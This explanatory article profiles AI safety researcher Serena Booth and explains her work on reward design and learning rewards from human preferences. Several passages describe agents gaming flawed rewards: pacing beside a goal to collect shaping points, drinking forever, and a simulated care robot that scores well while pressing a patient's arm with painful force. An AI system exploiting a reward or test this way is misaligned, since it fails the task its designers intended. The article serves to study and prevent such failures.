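# Serena Booth on reward design, human preferences and AI policy

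## Who Serena Booth is and what problem the research addresses

Serena Booth is an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University who works on human-AI interaction and AI safety. She studies specifications, meaning whatever people give an AI system to tell it what to do, whether a mathematical formula, a set of preferences, demonstrations or written instructions. She asks how people can write a correct specification and how they can then know that the system learned what they meant.

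Booth raises both questions in *Serena Booth*, a profile of a few sentences on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The profile is also her most direct public statement about AI risk. Asked why she cares about existential safety (preventing catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), Booth writes that AI could benefit humanity and that the risks are "equally tremendous". She then calls specification design "central to AI safety".

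That commits Booth to a view of the stakes and of where her own subject fits. She doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is, when it might happen or how it would come about, and she doesn't ask for a particular policy. The listing also doesn't commit her to the institute's politics. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) describes frontier AI development as "unsafe and unaccountable", but Booth doesn't say this in her profile. Researchers don't have to hold that view to join. The institute's *AI Existential Safety Membership Community* invites those who want artificial general intelligence, "if ever developed", to be safe and beneficial, and offers them student funding and travel support.

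### Career

Booth earned a bachelor's degree at Harvard in 2016, then a master's in 2020 and a doctorate in 2023 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Brown University's *Serena Booth*. Between the two universities, she spent two years at Google working on search and augmented reality. Rising Stars in EECS's *Serena Booth* lists her position there as associate product manager. In Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, Booth says she left because she was concerned about how much power the company had and wanted to think about managing such power "rather than just participate in it".

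At MIT she joined the Interactive Robotics Group, which Julie Shah leads. During her doctorate she also collaborated with the engineering company Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, and most of the papers on reward functions came out of that collaboration. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Booth, Knox and colleagues, lists all three institutions as her affiliations.

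From 2023 to 2025, Booth worked for the US Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs as an AI policy fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Berkman Klein Center's *Serena Booth* also lists a 2025 fellowship in law and society at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. She has been on the Brown faculty since 2025. Her funders include the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute.

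### Reinforcement learning in a small grid

Much of Booth's technical work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. For example, an agent might have to travel across a four-by-four grid from the bottom-left corner to a goal in the top-right. The square it is on is its state, and its actions are to move up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is, and the attempt ends when it reaches the goal. The shortest route takes six moves. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every state, such as "go right until the wall, then up".

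A reward function gives the agent a number after each move. What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of those numbers over the whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.9. The six-move route then has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and a twelve-move route has a return of 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, so the agent does better by taking the shorter route. If γ is 1, both routes have a return of 1 and their length makes no difference.

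The choice of γ can change which action is best. An agent choosing between 1 point now and 2 points one step later should take the 1 if γ is below 0.5 and wait if it is above. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Booth's frequent coauthor W. Bradley Knox works out the effect for self-driving cars that act every tenth of a second. Even at γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead keeps only a tenth of its value, and events a minute away count for almost nothing.

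RL research commonly treats the reward function as a given part of the problem, which comes with the environment and which the researcher only has to solve. In an interview with Brown CS (2024), Booth called this view "dogma" and "patently false". The reward function is written by a person who is trying to express a task.

In the grid, the most faithful reward is 1 for reaching the goal. If the task metric, the true measure of success, is whether the agent gets there, this reward matches it exactly, and no policy can get any reward without arriving. But the agent starts by moving more or less at random, and only 20 of the 4,096 possible sequences of six moves end at the goal, about 1 in 205. Longer sequences can also reach it, but until the agent arrives, every reward is 0 and it has no evidence that any move was better than another. On a ten-by-ten grid, a random sequence of eighteen moves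 follows one of the shortest routes about once in 1.4 million tries. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and Booth and colleagues note that designers rarely use sparse rewards in practice because the agent can go so long without feedback.

Designers instead add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Of 19 papers on RL for autonomous driving, Knox found shaping in 13. Knox uses one obvious rule for the grid as an example of a mistake: 1 point for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other. The table compares this rule with three alternatives, at γ = 0.9, for an agent that walks straight to the goal and for one that walks five moves and then paces back and forth beside the goal for ever.

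| Reward rule | Return for walking straight to the goal | Return for pacing beside the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, 0 otherwise | 0.59 | 0 |
| −1 for every move until arrival | −4.69 | −10 |
| 1 for a move towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 4.69 | 6.89 |
| 1 on arrival, plus 1 for a move towards the goal and −1 for a move away | 5.28 | 3.78 |

Under the third rule, the pacing agent gets the highest total reward. Stepping back carries no penalty and lets the agent collect another reward for stepping forward, whereas arriving ends the rewards. The designer judged each move separately, but the agent maximises the total.

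For a task where speed matters, Knox prefers the second rule, which subtracts 1 for every move. Without discounting, the return is the negative of the time taken, so a person can see what the agent will minimise. He also considers subtracting 1 only for moves that do not approach the goal. That happens to produce the right behaviour in this grid, but it fails if the goal moves or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead there. Shi and Knox (2026) make the same criticism of shaping in general in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*: designers' beliefs about how to do a task get into a reward function that should specify only the outcome.

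Some shaping is safe, meaning it leaves the best policy unchanged. The standard method, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, gives every state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the score is the negative of the distance to the goal and γ is 1, a step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away loses 1, as in the last row of the table. These added rewards sum to zero over any loop, so the agent gets hints but can't gain extra reward by going in circles. Designers seldom use safe shaping. Knox examined in detail eight of the driving papers with shaping and found none that used a recognised safe method.

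Language models now write many reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the usual loop, in which a model proposes reward code, an RL algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. Rewards from such systems typically far outperform human-written ones, but there is still a tension between making a reward easy to learn from and making it faithful. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reference reward, and all 9 looked unnatural to the raters, though there were only two raters, both among the paper's authors. Two scripted policies reached comparable scores by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. In these tasks the problem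 was the benchmark's reference reward, so a better search for high scores would not have fixed it.

### Learning the reward from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives a reward function from people's comparisons instead of a handwritten formula. A person looks at two segments, which are short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and picks the better one. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that would have made the collected choices likely, and usually a second round of training teaches the agent to maximise it. To calculate how likely a choice is, the algorithm relies on a preference model, an assumption about how a person's hidden reward function produces choices. The common assumption is that people tend to pick the segment with the larger sum of rewards. In the standard form of this model, a segment that leads by 1 point has a 73 per cent chance of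 being chosen, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95 per cent chance. Developers fine-tuned ChatGPT and similar language models this way, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) recount in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. For language models, however, people mostly compare single steps, each of which is a whole response. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this hides differences between preference models that matter when behaviour spans many steps.

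Booth is first author of the study of trial-and-error reward design, which found that experts make systematic errors when they write reward functions by hand. Knox and Stephane Hatgis-Kessell led the work on preferences. They are equal first authors of *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which proposes that people judge segments by the quality of the decisions in them. Booth is third of its six authors. She is fourth of seven on the 2023 paper, with Knox first, and third of four on the 2025 paper, with Hatgis-Kessell first. Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives A Reinforcement Learning Conference Outstanding Paper Award* (2025) reports that a further paper, on a metric to help practitioners check a reward function, builds on Booth's dissertation and won an award at the 2025 conference.

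### The current project

In May 2026, Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026) announced that Booth had received a CAREER award, which the US National Science Foundation gives to junior faculty who combine research with teaching. The award is worth $442,685 and is listed as ending in August 2031. Its abstract, the National Science Foundation's *CAREER*, outlines her current plans. It says that instructions can be "too rigid, too vague, or simply incorrect", and attributes these failures to the people who write them, who have limited information and make common cognitive mistakes.

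The first strand of the project uses those mistakes as data. Booth plans to build probabilistic models of how people reason when they specify a task, including the errors they regularly make, so that an AI system can infer the likely goal from a flawed instruction. In Bayesian terms, the system would weigh each possible goal by how plausible it was beforehand and how likely someone with that goal would be to give this instruction. For example, the designer who gives 1 point per step towards the goal has written a rule that, read literally, rewards endless pacing. Because people often score single steps and forget the total, a system with a good model of human error would infer that the designer wanted the agent to reach the goal.

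An odd instruction may express a common goal badly or an unusual goal well, and it is impossible to tell which from the instruction alone. A system that corrects people's mistakes could therefore also "correct" somebody who meant exactly what they wrote. Avoiding this depends heavily on having an accurate model of human error, so the project pairs the inference with empirical studies of how people make decisions.

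The second strand of the research uses more kinds of evidence, which should also help. Booth wants systems to learn from preferences, demonstrations, explanations, gestures and structured debate together, with new algorithms and interfaces to resolve conflicts between them. For example, a person might demonstrate a slow, careful route but then choose the faster of two recorded routes.

In the third strand, Booth drops the assumption that there is one right reward function. If half of a car's passengers want the quickest trip and half want the smoothest, a single function that averages their preferences may suit neither group. Booth proposes methods for learning several reward models that reflect such differences. This work appears in the abstract under "Personalization and Governance". The grant's teaching plans include a graduate course on AI policy and an expansion of the AI Policy Summer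 School that Booth leads.

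## Writing a reward function by hand and testing it

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 RL practitioners and found that 22 had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They wrote a function, trained an agent on it and changed the function if they didn't like the result. Seven had closed a loophole that the agent was exploiting, and thirteen had changed the function because the agent had stopped improving. All eight self-driving car research teams that described their design process to Knox also worked this way.

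Each trial tests a reward function together with one learning algorithm and its settings, so when a change to the function helps, the designer can't tell whether the function now describes the task better or only suits that algorithm.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

To tell these apart, Booth and colleagues needed a task whose true measure of success they knew. They adapted Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world from a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step.

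The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back.

A reward function here is a list of four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent gets a when it is hungry and thirsty, b when it is hungry but not thirsty, c when it is thirsty but not hungry, and d when it is neither. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer who wants faster learning might raise b to hint that drinking is a useful step toward eating. The reward doesn't depend on the agent's location, so there is little room for elaborate shaping, and the task is a fairly easy test of a designer.

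### Reward functions that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data closely and then do badly on new data. A reward function r₁ overfits if it beats some alternative r₂ in the settings where the designer tested it but loses to r₂ across a wider range of settings:

E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁], and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

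M is the task metric, and E is its average over the trained agents' behaviour. D₁ is the set of algorithms, settings and environments the designer tried, and D is the wider range.

For the first experiments, each of the four numbers took one of nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers threw out functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns. They varied the discount factor (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and the learning rate (0.25 and 0.05), which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates. The score was the number of hunger-free steps over all 2,000 training attempts, so it measured how fast an agent learned as well as what it learned.

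They then ranked the reward functions under each setting and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations between rankings under different discount factors were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12, and the correlation between rankings under the two learning rates was 0.11. Even at 0.12, a designer who chose the better of two reward functions under one discount factor would have the better one under the other only about 56 per cent of the time.

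With only ten runs per function, random variation between runs also pushes such correlations towards zero. But the gaps remained when the researchers retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 hunger-free steps out of a possible 400,000 at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99.

They also retested the best functions from each setting against the best from other settings, and the setting's own winner did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at 0.99, which matched the winner at 0.5 and clearly beat the winner at 0.8. This function is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and then reduced by 0.05. Because every attempt lasts 200 steps, the change doesn't affect how policies rank. The result is some evidence for staying close to the true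 metric, though not a guarantee. At the higher learning rate, the same function averaged about 54,000 steps, against about 77,000 for [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05].

Changing the algorithm made as much difference. The researchers compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: DDQN, A2C and PPO. Training an agent with one of these three takes minutes, so they used only 107 reward functions, all of which people had written in the study described below. The highest correlation was 0.25, between PPO and A2C, which have a similar design. The correlation between PPO and Q-learning was 0.13, and the correlations for the other four pairs were between −0.08 and −0.01. These figures are imprecise because there were so few functions, and each algorithm ran with one fixed set of settings, so other settings might have given different results.

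The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave the most striking result. Over ten runs, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 hunger-free steps out of a possible million, while A2C agents averaged 107, so the A2C agents essentially never learned to eat. The gap shrank in 30 further runs, as one would expect after picking out the most extreme result, but DDQN agents still averaged about 139,000 steps against 15,000 for A2C, a ninefold difference.

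This complicates comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune a reward function while developing their own algorithm and then test another algorithm with it, the other algorithm may perform worse because of the reward function.

### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design reward functions. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They were paid $40, plus $10 if the resulting agent ranked in the top ten. All the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], so nobody needed to shape the reward, but 97 per cent of participants did. On average, participants tried about four reward functions.

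The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted function directly, so that a learning algorithm's failure could not be mistaken for a flaw in the function. A function was valid if its best policy did the intended task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the functions were valid, compared with only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant, P20, tried a function that produced 138,092 hunger-free steps with DDQN and then submitted one that produced 1,031.

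The 68 per cent figure depends on a loose test. The margin was 20,000 steps over 5,000 attempts, or four steps per attempt, and a win with any one algorithm was enough. The researchers also set aside each participant's own algorithm and settings, so they didn't check whether the final choice was better where the participant had tested it, which is the first half of their inequality. When they averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfit.

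The transcripts suggest why so many functions were invalid. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the four states by how good each was and turned the ranking into numbers. P28 reasoned this way about three states and said of the fourth, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value". Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

P25's function, for example, was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. It gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which is the best state, and −1 for being both, which is the worst. P25 thought that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. This is a sensible ranking of the states. But an agent that stands at the water and only drinks is always hungry, and is thirsty about a tenth of the time.

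| State | P25's reward | Approximate share of steps | Contribution per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 10% | −0.10 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 0% | 0 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.17 |

Over 200 steps, the agent earns roughly 34 points, ignoring discounting and the first walk to the water, but scores zero on the task. By a similar rough calculation, an agent that does fetch food earns about −0.1 per step when food and water are nine steps apart. It spends long walks both hungry and thirsty, and often has to turn back for another drink before it reaches the food. Drinking forever is therefore the better policy under P25's numbers, though it would earn nothing under [0, 0, 1, 1].

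Knowing about the trap wasn't always enough to avoid it. P23 warned that if the agent got a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, it would "accumulate positive rewards at the water". But P23's own function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

These percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Booth and colleagues studied one toy task. Their "experts" included seven advanced undergraduates, and passing an in-depth RL course was enough to qualify. Participants had an hour, and the bonus went to those with the best-scoring agents, so tuning the reward to one algorithm was a reasonable way to compete. They also knew the true metric, which is rare in practice. This arguably makes the result worse, since they could have copied the metric and mostly chose not to.

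The mistake also occurs outside toy tasks. Knox checked nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and found that seven gave a higher return to a car that drives halfway and crashes than to one that stays parked. In his simplified illustration, a car gains 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash, so it ends with 3 points, while the parked car gets 0.

### Defining the reward twice

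Booth and colleagues advise practitioners to write two versions of the reward function. The first defines the problem and is used to judge the result. The second is a training aid that the designer can tune as freely as the learning rate. In Hungry Thirsty, [0, 0, 1, 1] would define the problem, and a designer could add a bonus for drinking during training as long as the final comparison used the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry.

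Knox gives the same advice and suggests plotting both returns during training as a check. If the shaped return keeps rising while the unshaped one falls, the agent is getting better at collecting the rewards added as hints and worse at the task. Keeping the functions separate also lets each have its own discount factor.

This seems clearly right to me as bookkeeping, but it leaves the hardest part untouched.

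 Somebody still has to write down the problem correctly, and for most real tasks there is no known metric to copy.

### Checking a draft against a person's ranking

People who can't write a metric can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to check a draft reward function before anyone trains an agent on it. Booth is the fourth of the paper's six authors. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares a person's ranking of recorded attempts (trajectories) with the ranking by return under the draft:

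σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If 8 of 10 pairs agree and there are no ties, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If one of the agreeing pairs becomes a tie under the reward function, the score drops to 5/√(10 × 9), about 0.53.

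P25's error would show up here. A person who wants the agent to eat ranks fetching food above endless drinking. P25's function gives drinking the higher return when the food is far away, so the pair counts as a disagreement. The calculation doesn't use a learning algorithm, which removes one way to overfit. The safe shaping described earlier doesn't affect the score if the attempts in each pair have the same starting conditions, because it then changes both returns by the same amount.

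The score treats all disagreements alike, however serious. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a reward function with a return of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the function scores 0.67 despite this serious disagreement.

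The choice of attempts also matters, because a set of similar ones can miss a fault that different ones would reveal. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied attempts closely tracked scores from 1,200, but a task with rare and dangerous failures may well need more.

In a study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a plot of the rankings. Their average workload rating on a seven-point scale was 3.19 without the coefficient, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with the plot as well. They took about half as long with the coefficient alone as without it (334 seconds against 661), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction and leaves out the time that ranking the attempts would take.

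The effects are large, but the set-up was favourable. Participants received a ranking from a "domain expert" that was the task metric itself, so the score contained information about the right answer. They also only had to choose between finished functions, which is much easier than writing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up that Booth did not co-author. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match the preferences of a person who had compared pairs of video clips. Everyone saw the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny and the standard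 errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The same researchers therefore had a computer choose the weights. The coefficient jumps when pairs switch order, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced the count with a smooth curve to fix this. The learned weights produced a 70 per cent landing rate, compared with 50 per cent for the usual method of learning from preferences, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The task's standard reward function reached 100 per cent.

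### Automating the trial and error

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a design loop that uses a language model. In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions for a robot that had to press a button. After identical training with PPO, the best function gave a success rate of 89 per cent and the worst gave zero. The system kept the best and had the model revise it. This loop is faster than the one practitioners follow, but it also selects a function by its results under a single algorithm, which is how overfitting arises.

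More elaborate versions of the loop mostly don't help. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped, and those were simple ones such as summarising the feedback for the model. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the model mainly adjusted weights and left the structure alone. High-scoring behaviour could be harmful as well as unnatural. One simulated care robot scored well on the benchmark's reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

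*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method that removes the trials altogether. It uses a dialogue between two language models to choose a few measurable features of a task, such as the share of a population in critical condition during a pandemic. It then generates pairs of hypothetical outcomes, collects a preference between the outcomes in each pair and fits weights to those preferences. The researchers used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare the resulting reward functions with a known target reward.

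For an insulin-dosing task that put health risks first, a language model that wrote the reward function directly from a realistic description scored 0.27. It scored 0.21 from a much more detailed description, which another model had produced from the target reward function's code. With a language model supplying the preferences, the new method scored 0.85 and 0.84 from the same two descriptions. Direct writing was nearly perfect when the target was just average traffic speed. When the target traded speed against safe distances, neither approach did well even with the detailed description (0.17 for direct writing and 0.20 for the new method). No people supplied preferences in these tests, and some of the invented outcomes may be physically impossible, so it is unclear whether a doctor or a traffic engineer could compare them sensibly.

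## Learning a reward function from people's preferences

RLHF needs no handwritten reward formula, but somebody still has to choose a preference model. If people don't choose the way the model assumes, the algorithm can learn the wrong reward function from honest answers. Three of Booth's papers with Knox and Hatgis-Kessell address this problem.

### Two models of how people choose

Comparing the models requires three definitions. The state value V\*(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and always acts as well as possible. The action value Q\*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference between them:

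A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the small grid, with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting, a square four moves from the goal has a value of −4. A step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 and leaves three moves, so its action value is −4 and its advantage is 0. A step away leaves five moves, so its action value is −6 and its advantage is −2.

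The usual preference model looks only at partial return, the sum of the rewards within a segment. For segments σ₁ and σ₂, the probability that a person picks σ₁ is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(Σr(σ₁) − Σr(σ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Knox and colleagues proposed replacing partial return with regret, which adds up how much each decision in the segment lost:

regret(σ) = Σ[V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)] = −ΣA\*(sₜ, aₜ)

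P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

Suppose one segment shows an agent taking two steps towards the goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Each has a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The regrets are 0 and 4, and logistic(4) is 0.98, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first segment 98 per cent of the time.

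When actions have predictable results, regret also equals V\*(start) − (Σr + V\*(end)). It therefore depends on the values of the segment's start and end states as well as on its partial return. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape has lowered the reward in its clip and the crash hasn't happened yet, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

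The models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it also has positive regret because it was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

### What the choices can reveal

Suppose people followed one of these preference models exactly and compared every possible pair of segments infinitely many times. The model is identifiable if their answers would always lead to a reward function with the same best policies as the hidden one.

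Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Only segments made up entirely of best actions have the lowest possible regret, which is 0. The choices therefore single out those segments, which show which actions are best in each state.

The partial return model can fail this test. Suppose an agent can stay safe and get 0, or gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 instead, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. But someone who compares outcomes by partial return without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. The answers are identical, so no algorithm could learn from them whether to gamble. Someone who chooses by regret would prefer gambling to safety when the prize is 11, even when the gamble loses, and would prefer safety when the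 prize is 9.

In theory, human error makes it possible to tell a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. If people's choices are as noisy as the logistic formula assumes, a person would pick safety over a win about 2 times in 100,000 when the prize is 11 and about 12 times in 100,000 when it is 9. A dataset of ordinary size would probably be too small to show the difference.

The partial return model has another failure that noise doesn't help with. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the totals of equally long segments by the same amount, so the model predicts the same choices even though the best policy can change completely. In the grid, a reward of −1 per move makes the agent hurry to the goal, while +1 per move makes it stay away for ever. Comparisons in which one segment ends early can reduce this problem, because the constant then affects the two totals differently.

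These proofs concern how informative the answers would be if people followed each model. Finding out whether people do follow either one requires data.

### What people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge how a delivery van drove on a ten-by-ten grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted a point or two per move. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of driving segments. The researchers removed people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

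They scored each model by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answers. Lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Chance (50 per cent each way) | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Roughly speaking, the models gave the observed answers a typical probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. Regret describes people's preferences better than partial return does, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Part of that shortfall comes from the measure itself, since no model can score below 0.69 on an answer of "same".

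The researchers then learned reward functions from the answers and computed the best policy for each. With about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest sample. With about 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually did slightly better. So the regret model's main practical advantage in this task was that it needed fewer answers.

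The test was fairly generous to partial return. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons, including segments that ended early, solely to help that model. Without this batch, the model produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

### Whether people can recognise a good decision

The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is less plausible when they know little about the task, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They designed the delivery grid so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out, and regret still fitted better. But judging driving on a small grid whose rules everyone has just learned is very different from judging, say, a surgical robot.

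Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, suggest a less demanding assumption that doesn't require people to know the best policy. In their model, a person adds up the rewards in a segment and then estimates how well the agent on screen would carry on from its last action. Under this model, people also prefer an agent that approaches the goal over one that moves away. But the main experiments compare training algorithms, so they provide little evidence on whether people really choose this way.

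There is also some direct evidence that people consider what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the person believes the agent will follow. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. If an annotator overrates the agent and picks the cliff road, training may produce an agent that tries it and falls off.

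Dandekar and colleagues tested this in simulation by varying how often an agent moved at random and how often the simulated annotator believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, its average return was 7.92 if the annotator knew this and 3.47 if the annotator assumed half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, the return was −7.36 if the annotator knew this and −8.45 if it assumed none were. But when a tenth were random, the return was higher if the annotator assumed none were (3.11) than if it knew the true rate (1.47).

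They also showed people a video of a self-driving car either driving well or crashing, then asked them to choose between faster and more cautious drives. A third group saw no video, and each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who saw the crash leaned more towards caution than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the no-video group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators representative behaviour from the current agent before they answer, and a selection that hid the agent's failures would be manipulation.

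### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation for why algorithms based on partial return work so well even if partial return describes people poorly. A standard algorithm looks for a function g whose sums over segments account for people's choices. This function approximates the reward function if people choose by partial return, but it approximates the optimal advantage if they choose by regret. In the second case, the engineer unknowingly uses the optimal advantage as a reward function.

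Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the approximation is exact. In every state, the best actions then have a reward of 0 and all other actions have a negative reward. No policy can achieve a return above 0, and an agent achieves 0 only by always taking a best action. The best policies are therefore the same as under the true reward function.

The exact optimal advantage is also a form of the safe shaping described earlier, with V\* as the score for each state. In the grid, a step towards the goal earns −1 plus 1 for getting closer, for a total of 0, and a step away earns −1 minus 1, or −2. The agent learns quickly because it can tell from each reward whether the move it just made was right. It doesn't even need RL, since it could simply take the action with the highest advantage.

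Learned values contain errors, though, and people's choices don't determine the constant. Suppose the algorithm adds 1.5 to every advantage in the grid. A step towards the goal is now worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5. An agent that takes the highest-valued action still walks to the goal. An agent that treats the values as rewards gains 1 point every time it steps back and forth, so it never finishes. If the values are too low, every loop loses points and the agent looks for a way to end the task, even if the task should go on indefinitely.

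Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that the total reward of the best loop would show which of these two ways of using the values works better. They tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, using simulated preferences that followed the regret model. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was correct in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

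Having so few differences helps explain why the mistake often goes unnoticed. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, with a reward of 0 at every step, brings the best value in each state closer to 0 and makes the mistake less harmful. It doesn't remove the bias completely, and Knox and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to trust the partial return model. They point out that RLHF is the main safeguard for language models.

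### What this means for language models

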